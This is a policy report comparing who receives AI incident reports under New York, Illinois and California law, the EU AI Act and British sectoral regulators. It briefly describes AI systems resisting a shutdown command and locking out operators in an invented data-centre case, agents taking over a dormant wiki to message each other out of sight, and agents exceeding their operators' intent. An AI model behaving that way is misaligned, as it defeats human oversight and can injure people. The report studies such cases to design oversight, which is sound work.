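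In September 2026, DIGIT got its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DFS staff who know cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and WRFA reported that more full-time staff would follow. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news item, puts the budget at $10.4 million for computer systems and staff. If that is right, it is about 17 times the $618,000 a year proposed for Cal OES, although DIGIT has a wider job.

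The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later the Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. She had chosen its leader and was still hiring. New York will have specialists in both the office that reads the reports and the office that can go to court. DFS has told large developers to file each summary of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of the quarter. They can follow another schedule only if DIGIT agrees, whereas in California they need only inform Cal OES.

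Binghamton University may help DIGIT with the technical work. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has launched a research centre there, with $55 million in donations and capital, to test advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT on reviewing developers' safety frameworks. The centre could supply the technical knowledge that a bank regulator lacks, but only if DIGIT can show it confidential incident reports. The Act lets DIGIT send them to "governmental entities". A centre at a state university may count as one, but it would be safer to settle the question before the first serious incident.

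The federal government may still disrupt these plans. President Trump's December 2025 executive order announced a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

### Illinois: two receivers for one report

Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law, SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as following the same template as the other two, with outside audits added. In May 2026, the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *IL SB0315*, which lists no House amendments.

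Legislators had considered a single receiver. According to its synopsis, another Illinois bill, SB 3312, the *AI Safety Measures Act*, would require developers to report critical safety incidents only to the emergency agency. SB 315 adds the Attorney General. These two receivers closely resemble the two bodies that New York's June 2025 bill would have given access to developers' safety protocols.

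Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to report to both bodies within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The Act sets no second starting point, so a developer cannot argue that the 72 hours begin only when it formally determines that there was an incident. Both bodies must review each report, and either may send it to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. Because the Attorney General receives reports directly, it does not depend on another body's decision to forward them.

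The emergency agency does most of the administrative work, often in consultation with the Attorney General. Besides receiving incident reports, it must:

- set up the channels for reporting incidents and for filing confidential summaries of internal-use risk;
- collect yearly disclosure statements from large developers and publish a list of the companies that have filed;
- estimate what the law costs to administer and charge large developers their shares, including any shortfall from earlier years;
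- write an annual report for the legislature and the Governor;
- identify any federal rules that developers may follow instead.

The agency can impose penalties of $1,000 a day for problems with disclosure statements. Only the Attorney General can seek larger penalties, which require going to court and have the same limits as New York's. SB 315 does not give the agency a general power to make rules, as DIGIT has.

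Illinois's provision for federal substitutes is broader than New York's. A developer that follows an approved federal rule counts as complying with the whole Illinois Act and does not have to send Illinois copies of its reports. The federal rule must also require independent audits, which makes approval harder. If a federal rule did qualify, the emergency agency and the Attorney General could both stop receiving incident reports directly.

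#### When the duties begin

The Paypers gives the start of 2027 as the date for the Illinois law. That is correct for incident reports but not for everything else:

| Duty in Illinois | Start date in the statute |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and disclosure statements | 1 January 2027 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | No separate date, so 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety frameworks | 1 January 2028 |
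| Yearly independent audits | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as large, if later |
| First annual report by the emergency agency | Due by 1 January 2029 |

The audits give the receivers something to compare with a developer's own account. An auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, and it checks whether the company follows its published framework, including its procedures for identifying and responding to incidents. Both receivers get a redacted copy of the audit report. During 2027, however, they will have incident reports but no audits to check them against.

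Employees' warnings can reach the same two offices. SB 315 protects staff who work on critical safety incidents if they go to the emergency agency or the Attorney General, and they may use the Attorney General's existing workplace hotline. Either office could notice that an employee and the company have described the same event differently. In California and New York, companies and employees report to different offices, which would have to share what they have. (James's office publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers in September 2026.)

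### One incident in three states

A hypothetical accident shows how the three laws would work together. A large San Francisco developer sells its frontier model in all three states and also uses it to run the power and cooling in a data centre. On Monday 1 March 2027, the model keeps running after a command to stop, locks out the operators and restores the current while a technician is repairing a cable, leaving her with burns that she survives. The engineers know what happened by nine that morning, but the company's safety committee does not meet until Friday, when it concludes that this was a loss of control causing bodily injury.

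If the operators are still locked out and someone else could be hurt, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. One call to the local police or fire service could satisfy all three laws. The Illinois statute lets the developer choose the appropriate authority, although Illinois Senate Democrats described the 24-hour report as going to the emergency agency and the Attorney General.

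The written reports come next. The dates below assume that the company discovered the incident, and had grounds for a reasonable belief, at nine on Monday.

| State | Who must get the report | Deadline | Who can go to court over a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Cal OES | Tuesday 16 March | The Attorney General, who may not have seen the report |
| New York | DIGIT | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | The Attorney General, if DIGIT forwards the report or the news arrives another way |
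| Illinois | The emergency agency and the Attorney General | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | The Attorney General, who already has the report |

A company that wanted more time would say it made its determination on Friday. In New York, it could then try to argue for a deadline of Monday 8 March. In California, it could claim it "discovered" a critical safety incident only on Friday, which would move that deadline to 20 March. The argument would fail in Illinois, where the facts known on Monday are enough to start the reporting period.

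California, the company's home state, may therefore be the last of the three states to learn of the incident. DIGIT could send its copy to Cal OES, but no law requires it to. Illinois's list of recipients includes the federal government and Illinois agencies but not agencies of other states.

The receivers can ask questions, alert other agencies and look for violations, but the three laws do not let them switch off the model, demand its logs or stop the company from using it in another data centre. The RAISE Act contains no "kill switch" requirements, though Hochul has said that New York could look into them, according to Spangler.

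There might be a violation to find. If the company's published framework promised that staff could always override the model, the accident suggests that the company broke that promise. Failing to follow the framework is a violation in New York from January 2027, but James may not have the report. The Illinois Attorney General will have it, but companies there don't have to follow their frameworks until 2028. Until then, he would probably have to argue that the company made a misleading statement about its framework or about catastrophic risk, which Illinois prohibits from the start.

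### Would companies be less frank with an Attorney General?

The objection to Illinois's arrangement is that companies may volunteer less if they fear punishment, as Wei and Heim's work on other industries suggests. An Illinois report goes straight to the official who can sue, and SB 315 contains no promise like the FAA's to keep most reports out of enforcement. Any penalties go into a fund in the Attorney General's name, which could make a company's lawyer more wary. The lawyer's safest course is to state the three required facts as blandly as possible and, in a doubtful case of deception, to conclude that it did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

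Much of that caution would exist anyway, because DIGIT and Cal OES can forward reports to their states' Attorneys General. The required report is also too short to include much candid detail. Having an incident is not itself a violation in any of the three states, but a large developer can be penalised for hiding a reportable one. A prosecutor who reads the reports directly can also spot late or evasive ones.

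Hochul's signing memo offered companies a milder reassurance, that a developer could describe the limits of what it knew about an incident if an outsider had modified the model. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read this as an attempt to soften liability for those who report. The reporting section that became law omits this assurance. The Act provides only that a large developer may still argue that someone or something else was responsible for the harm.

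For compulsory reports, Illinois probably closes a gap while making companies only slightly less frank. The loss of frankness is likely to be greater for information that companies choose to give, such as an amended report, a near miss or an incident involving a less powerful model. SB 315 encourages reports about less powerful models but doesn't protect the companies that send them. A promise not to use voluntary reports for penalties would solve most of this problem, and the Attorney General would still receive the compulsory ones.

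Illinois may also affect what companies tell the other two states. A developer that operates in all three must report to the Illinois Attorney General within 72 hours, and it is unlikely to risk giving Cal OES a different account twelve days later. After January 2027, California may therefore lose any frankness it hoped to gain by choosing an office that cannot sue. Cal OES's summary of 2026 could provide a rough baseline because that is the only year in which California's law operates alone, but with so few companies reporting, a change in the numbers would be hard to interpret.

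## The European Union: national authorities and the AI Office

The American state laws cover only the developers of the most powerful AI models. The EU's AI Act also covers AI systems that hospitals, banks and employers use, and which body receives an incident report depends on what failed. If a high-risk AI system causes a serious incident, Article 73 requires its provider, the company that sells it under its own name, to tell the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. These national authorities check products on sale and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the most capable ones, whose failure could do damage across the EU. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced AI and also promotes its use.

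The EU changed this scheme in July 2026, before most of it had taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and moved some reports from national authorities to the AI Office.

### What counts as a serious incident

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

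- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as the rules against discrimination;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Software that rejects job applicants for being pregnant could meet this definition, though none of the three American state laws would require anyone to report it. A model that deceives its developer would meet the definition only if the deception led to one of the listed harms.

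The definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly, so it covers tools that only advise people. If a doctor follows bad advice from such a tool and the patient is badly hurt, the provider has to report a serious incident, but not if a nurse overrules the advice in time. Disruption to infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible, so a blackout that engineers repair by the evening may not count.

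A system can be high-risk either because it is part of a product that needs outside approval, such as a medical device or a lift, or because it serves a purpose listed in the Act. The list includes hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients by urgency. A general-purpose chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose of blood thinner is probably not high-risk, because nobody sells it to advise on doses. Its developer might still have to report the incident to the AI Office if the model behind the chatbot has systemic risk.

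### Deadlines for systems and models

Article 55 requires developers to report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities, but it sets no deadline in days. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show how they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose AI models has the same deadlines, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

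| Event | High-risk system (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| "Widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
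| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
| Later reports | A complete report, if the first was incomplete | Updates every 4 weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

For high-risk systems, these deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is counted from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. If the count starts when the hospital becomes aware, a hospital that waits twelve days to contact the provider leaves it three days to report.

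In addition to the report, Article 73 requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. California's four-item report comes with no similar duties.

The Code requires earlier warning of stolen weights than California does. A developer that has signed it must report a theft within five days, and act legal's list does not require the theft to have injured anyone. But the Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect. A developer that has not signed must still report without undue delay, but can argue about how much delay is undue.

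In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission's spokesperson would not say when OpenAI sent the report, so outsiders cannot judge how long OpenAI took to send it. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy, and the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting strange behaviour that harms nobody.

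Another problem is that the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether it should. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

### Sectors that already report

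Many companies already have to tell a regulator when their products fail, and the AI Act tries not to make them do it twice. (For cyber incidents, the Commission has proposed a single entry point for reports under several laws.)

Medical devices are the clearest exception. If an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, to an authority chosen by each country. The provider reports deaths and injuries to the device regulator under medical device law.

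The same limit applies to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses if their provider has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. The Act does not name these laws, but they probably include those covering banks and operators of critical infrastructure, which already report serious failures to their own supervisors. Whether the limit applies depends on who provides the system. A power company that builds its own control software might have to report an AI failure only under infrastructure law. A software firm that sells the same tool to power companies might have no equivalent duty, and would then have two days to report under Article 73.

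Finance also has its own authority for receiving incident reports. When a regulated bank or insurer provides or uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services, the financial supervisor acts as market surveillance authority, unless the country picks another body. The EU rule applies to financial firms, whereas New York gave a financial regulator authority over AI developers.

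Article 73 does not cover AI in cars, trains and several other kinds of transport, because the Act leaves that AI to each industry's own law. The Omnibus did the same for machinery. To avoid a gap, the Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect the AI Act's rules, including Article 73. These should apply by 2 August 2028.

Where these exceptions apply, Article 73 covers only the kind of harm that older laws seldom require anyone to report. A device regulator expects reports of injured patients, but it may never have received one about software that gave disabled patients lower priority. A market surveillance authority that receives a report about fundamental rights must inform the national bodies that protect them, such as an equality body. The drawback is that reports about one product can go to different authorities, so an official who collects AI Act reports might learn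 that a medical device discriminates but not that it has also killed someone.

### The guidance is still a draft

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission consulted on a draft from 26 September to 7 November. *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* calls the draft a working document that does not prejudge the final decision. The Commission's page still presented the guidance as a draft at the end of May 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. The law firm Latham & Watkins had expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026.

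Nothing in the guidance is therefore settled, but it does show how officials read the Act:

- An incident or malfunction can include misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour, according to the law firm Hunton.
- Whether damage to property is serious depends partly on the importance of the property and on whether the damage is permanent, while environmental harm should be irreversible or long-lasting, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explains.
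- The draft covers only Article 73. Freshfields points out that it does not deal with developers' separate duty to report to the AI Office.

The draft also discusses how Article 73 fits with other reporting laws. Companies need guidance most on this point, because a bank or a power company has to know which of its existing duties count as equivalent. Spain's AI supervisory agency has already published its own guide to reporting serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*. If other countries do the same, a company that sells in many of them could face different interpretations of Article 73.

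Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance assumes each incident involves one system and one cause. They describe German petrol stations whose pricing algorithms reacted to each other and pushed prices up without any agreement to raise them. They want the guidance to recognise that interactions between systems can cause unexpected behaviour. A rise in petrol prices would probably not be a serious incident whoever caused it, so the example doesn't show much about Article 73. The objection is more convincing where one company's product contains another company's model, which is already common.

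### What each receiver can order

A national market surveillance authority has far more power than Cal OES or DIGIT. It must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. Under EU product law, it can order the provider to correct the system, and can have it withdrawn or recalled if the risk is serious. It can demand full access to the provider's documentation and training data, and can see the source code if it needs the code to check compliance and other tests have not been enough. Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

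The authority must also notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not the authority has acted on it. It sends the notice through the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, which should let other countries' authorities see the warning. None of the American state laws requires the receiving body to forward every report.

A national authority cannot order changes to a general-purpose model, however, because only the Commission enforces the rules on models. If the authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about a model, despite all appropriate efforts to get it, it can ask the AI Office to obtain the information. The AI Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

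Through the AI Office, the Commission can demand documents from a model's developer, evaluate the model, and require the developer to correct, restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to TNW, these fines cover developers that refuse corrective measures or supply incomplete information. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

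The AI Office has a second set of powers over the AI systems it supervises directly. It can order a company to explain a system, give access to it and preserve data. Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. A company that obstructs them can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. But the engineers and logs that matter most in an investigation of an American developer are likely to be in the United States, where the inspectors have no power to enter premises.

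The AI Office needs staff to use these powers. The Omnibus says the office should get enough permanent employees with technical expertise, but it sets no number and leaves funding to the normal budget process.

### What the Omnibus moved to Brussels

Before the Omnibus, the AI Office could supervise an AI system if one company had made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. Incident reports about such systems still went to national authorities. The AI Office is now the only supervisor of two groups of systems:

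- systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group made both;
- systems that are, or are built into, one of the very large online platforms or search engines designated under EU law.

The exceptions to the first group keep many high-risk systems with national authorities. These systems include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, safety systems for critical infrastructure, systems used in the administration of justice, and some systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide.

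Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision must report serious incidents directly to the Office, as the law firm Abreu Advogados advises its clients. The reports therefore go to the people who already supervise the model inside the system. They can order changes to both the system and the model, which no national authority can do.

But the country where the harm happened may no longer be told about it. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider, or its legal representative, is situated. Suppose an American developer has its legal representative in Ireland, and the developer's own hiring tool discriminates against applicants in Poland. The AI Office must tell the Irish authority, but the new reporting rule does not require it to tell the Polish one, which would have received the report directly under Article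 73.

The Polish authority would still supervise the employer that used the tool, because the AI Office's exclusive role covers users only when they belong to the provider's corporate group. The Polish authority might hear about the incident only from that employer. If it suspected the developer of breaking the law, it could ask the AI Office to investigate, which would have up to four months to say whether it would act.

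For the large platforms, there is an additional barrier between the Commission officials who enforce the regulation and those who already enforce the EU's platform law against the same companies. According to the regulation's preamble, officials can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

#### When the duties apply

According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, the AI Office's exclusive role and new powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Most of the incident reports the Office should receive about AI systems will come later.

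| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55, on incidents involving models with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 73; fines for developers of general-purpose models; the AI Office's exclusive supervision of some systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices |

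The Omnibus postponed the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk but not Article 73, so for now Article 73 probably covers nothing. One reason the regulation gives for the delay is that countries were late in setting up their national authorities, so some of the bodies meant to receive reports might not have been ready.

Older systems get longer still. If a provider has already put a high-risk system on the market by the relevant date, the new duties generally do not apply until it significantly changes the design. A triage tool first sold in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 73 for years. (The Act sets a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities.)

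### A hospital's triage tool

The arrangement is easiest to follow through an invented case. In January 2029, a 38-year-old woman arrives at a hospital in Lyon with chest pain. The hospital sorts emergency patients with a tool that a Dutch company built on an American developer's general-purpose model with systemic risk. The tool labels her pain as anxiety and gives the nurse a recommendation to let her wait. Four hours later she has a heart attack that causes permanent damage.

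The developer had updated its model the week before, and nobody knows yet that the new version tends to mistake heart trouble in younger women for anxiety.

The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the tool is high-risk whether or not it is also a medical device. But who must be told about the incident does depend on whether it is one. Software that helps staff diagnose patients usually is a medical device, while software that only manages a queue may not be. Some of the reports also depend on what people have found out about the incident by then.

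| Who reports | Who must be told | Under which law | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The Dutch company, then the French market surveillance authority | AI Act, Article 26 | As soon as it identifies a serious incident |
| The Dutch company | The French market surveillance authority | AI Act, Article 73 | If the tool is not a medical device, within 15 days |
| The Dutch company | The French medical device regulator | Medical device law | If the tool is a medical device |
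| The Dutch company | The authority France has chosen for such reports | AI Act, Article 73 | If the tool is a medical device and the incident breached fundamental rights |
| The French authority | The Commission | AI Act, Article 73 | Immediately |
| The French authority | French bodies that protect fundamental rights | AI Act, Article 73 | If the report concerns fundamental rights |
| The American developer | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay, if it learns of the incident |

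The French authority can order the Dutch company to correct the tool or withdraw it in France. The company might return to the previous version of the model, or add a rule that a doctor must see every patient with chest pain. Either change would protect patients in Lyon, but only the Commission can require the model's developer to repair it.

If the developer had made the triage tool itself, it would report to the AI Office instead of the French authority, and the AI Office could order changes to both the tool and the model. But if the tool was a medical device, the exception for regulated products would apply and the French authority would keep the case.

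#### Where the model's fault could go unseen

Information is most likely to be lost between the Dutch company and the American developer. Article 73 requires the company to investigate its own system and inform the authorities, but not to tell the developer whose model it uses. The company may still tell the developer, either because its contract requires it or to complain. But it could instead switch to another supplier and show the French authority that the tool now works, which would end the case. The authority would have done its job, but the faulty model would still be in use elsewhere.

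The developer might then have nothing to report. Article 55 requires it to keep track of serious incidents, but its logs of questions and answers don't show what happened to the patient afterwards. To the developer, the exchange in Lyon could look like thousands of others in which a patient really was anxious.

Suppose other companies have built an Italian insurer's claims assistant and a German medical advice line on the same model. An incident at the insurer might be reported to a financial supervisor and one at the advice line to a device regulator, under separate laws. Each regulator would see only one odd mistake in one product. If the advice line's staff caught the errors in time, nobody would have to report them.

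The AI Office is best placed to notice the pattern, because the Commission receives every national notification under Article 73 as well as the developers' own reports. Noticing it depends on each notification identifying the model and its version, which Article 73 does not require, although the Commission's template could. It also depends on the medical cases reaching the Commission. The Act requires national authorities to notify the Commission of "any serious incident", but it is unclear whether this includes injuries that device makers report only under medical device law.

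The duty to report breaches of fundamental rights is unlikely to fill that gap. A model that underestimates heart trouble in women may well breach the rules against discrimination, and the Dutch company would then have to report the breach under the AI Act even if its tool was a medical device. But revealing discrimination requires comparing many patients, and different regulators may hold the reports that would prompt the comparison.

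If the woman had arrived in November 2026, the Dutch company would probably have had no duty to report under Article 73. The device regulator would have heard about her if the tool was a medical device. Otherwise, the AI Act would have guaranteed a report only if the developer had somehow found out what happened in Lyon.

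## Existing regulators with a central hub: British and American proposals

The United Kingdom has no dedicated AI regulator and leaves AI to the bodies that already oversee medicines, banks, exams, broadcasting and personal data. At least 13 of them have some responsibility for it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Whether a company has to report an AI failure, and to whom, therefore depends mostly on the industry where it happened. Britain relies almost entirely on the kind of existing sector reporting for which EU law makes exceptions.

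In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official ethics adviser, concluded that Britain did not need an AI regulator and that existing regulators should adapt to AI in their own sectors, according to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*. The government set out its approach in 2023, citing flexibility, agility and innovation. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* raised the question at the time of whether some issues would fall into gaps between regulators. Harper (2026), a member of the House of Lords who served in that government, told the Lords in June that he opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to apply common principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation.

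### What a sectoral regulator brings

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is a strong example of the approach. Patients and health workers can use its Yellow Card scheme to report side effects of medicines and faults in medical devices, including software. Manufacturers have a separate legal duty to report serious incidents.

Suppose a hospital in Leeds uses software that reads chest X-rays and moves urgent ones to the top of the queue. After an update, it starts missing collapsed lungs in images from portable scanners. A radiologist finds one such image at the bottom of the list, six hours late, and submits a Yellow Card report that gives the product's name and version and describes what happened to the patient.

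The MHRA's staff would recognise that the software is failing the patients for whom a delay is most dangerous, because hospitals use portable scanners for people who are too ill to move. The staff could then act in several ways, few of which are open to California's emergency office. They could look for similar reports from other hospitals and ask the manufacturer to investigate. If the danger was serious, they could order the manufacturer to stop supplying the product or to recall it, and send hospitals a safety alert through a channel they already use.

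But the scheme depends on somebody noticing the fault. A broken infusion pump stops or sounds an alarm, but software that misses a collapsed lung produces an ordinary-looking result. The radiologist may attribute the error to one difficult image, and staff might have to compare several hundred scans to show that the update caused it. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) points out that AI devices change often and perform differently with different data, staff and routines, so a single assessment before sale may not be enough. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on the subject and promised stronger checks, led by the MHRA, on products already in use.

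The MHRA's mandate is the other limit, since a general-purpose chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may not count as a medical device.

Other regulators have the same kind of local knowledge. The law firm TLT (2026) describes the Financial Conduct Authority's review of how financial firms use and prepare for frontier models with cyber capabilities. The regulator found that a firm's gains from such a model depend on its governance, controls and human oversight, not on which model it picks. A new AI agency would need time to learn that much about banks. But regulators also need money for staff to read the AI reports. Those who gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 wanted more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly.

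### The missing central picture

Shaffer Shane argued for a British hub in *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that studies extreme risks. He wrote that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then responsible for AI policy, had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. He argued that some regulators would collect some reports, but that these would probably miss new kinds of harm from the most advanced models, and ministers would then learn about those harms from the news.

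He wanted incident reports to let the government correct its regulation as problems appeared, respond quickly to major incidents, and warn the officials who assess larger risks. His three recommendations were modest:

- create a system through which the government reports incidents in its own use of AI, perhaps by extending the standard form on which public bodies describe their algorithms;
- ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps are;
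- build a team in DSIT to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database that could eventually take in all the reports British regulators receive.

Regulators would thus still receive reports for their own sectors. DSIT would fill the most urgent gap first and analyse the wider pattern of incidents. The proposal calls for capacity to respond to incidents, but its summary does not call for new legal powers over companies, so regulators would presumably still have to issue any orders.

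Shaffer Shane's examples include a public body's AI system that wrongly cut off benefits, another that marked students' exams incorrectly, and a chatbot that encouraged a Belgian man to end his life in 2023. These examples raise the question of which British regulator would have received a report of each.

#### Benefits

The Department for Work and Pensions pays most British benefits. If its software wrongly stopped disability payments, the department would be both the software's operator and the public body in charge of the policy. No outside regulator supervises its decisions the way the MHRA supervises devices. A claimant can ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal, but a successful appeal corrects one person's payment and may reveal nothing about the software.

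Two regulators might take an interest. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, including the rules on automated decisions, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate discrimination. But a claimant would first have to realise that software was involved. The department must tell the ICO about serious breaches of personal data security, but a wrong decision is not usually one, so the department probably wouldn't have to report it to anyone.

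#### Exams

Ofqual is the obvious body to receive reports of AI incidents in England's exams. It regulates qualifications, and exam boards must notify it of events that could harm students. If a board's AI marking system gave thousands of pupils the wrong grade, the board should notify Ofqual, which could order it to correct the grades.

That works less well when the regulator is responsible for the mistake. In August 2020, after the pandemic had led the government to cancel exams, Ofqual used a statistical model of its own to set A-level grades. The model lowered nearly 40% of the grades that schools had proposed, and the government abandoned it within days. A school reporting the problem to its regulator would have been reporting it to the model's designer. (The model was simple by AI standards, but the conflict of interest would be the same with a more advanced one.)

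#### A companion chatbot

If the Belgian case had happened in Britain in early 2023, probably no regulator would have been responsible for it. The chatbot was not a medical device, and Parliament had not yet passed the Online Safety Act, which gave the communications regulator, Ofcom, powers over online services. Even that Act dealt mainly with content that people share with each other or find through search engines, so a private conversation with a chatbot could fall outside it.

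The official most likely to hear about the death would have been a coroner, who investigates unnatural deaths. In England and Wales, a coroner who sees a risk of further deaths must write to whoever could reduce it, and the recipient must reply within 56 days. A coroner could therefore have warned the company or a government department. But coroners investigate deaths one case at a time, and nobody would have told them about other users who survived after the same chatbot encouraged them to harm themselves.

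The examples support Shaffer Shane's claim that there are gaps. Two of them also explain why he put the government's own systems first, because a department that uses AI badly may have no regulator above it. The government could require its own departments to report without waiting for a new law.

### Since 2024

The government has moved slowly on all three recommendations. In September 2026 it published a toolkit to help public bodies manage the risks of their AI projects, which TLT describes as part of a preference for practical tools over AI-specific rules. The toolkit does not create a central body to receive reports of AI failures. The government has also not yet introduced its promised AI bill. A witness told the Joint Committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the government meant the bill to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". A bill that narrow would do little to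 help someone if an older system had stopped their benefits.

The department that Shaffer Shane wanted to host the hub has since changed. After a new Prime Minister took office in July 2026, Kanishka Narayan became AI minister in both the Cabinet Office and a larger Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended in several cases over the summer. Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to a Commons committee that the government was examining how existing institutions needed to respond and was keeping all options open.

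The most definite step so far came on 12 October, when the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. They plan to do this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider regime around it. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the bill covers services such as health, energy and water, and would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. Rules built around essential services might cover an agent that disrupts a hospital, but would probably miss all three examples above.

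At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says "governments and the public" should be told about the risks. Burnham did not say which body should receive the reports.

### Two committees ask for a regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, thinks the present system needs more than better coordination. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, found that many regulators are responsible for some AI harms but none coordinates the others. It also found that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, although these often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks.

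In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights says it wants Parliament to create a single, independent AI body. The body would give people one central place to take concerns about AI, monitor harms, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. In the benefits case, a claimant would no longer have to work out whether the problem was data protection or discrimination before finding a regulator. The body could also approach the software's developer, whom the claimant may never have heard of.

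The ICO, however, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. That may be right for privacy, where the ICO has a broad mandate, but it does not help with incidents that involve no misuse of personal data.

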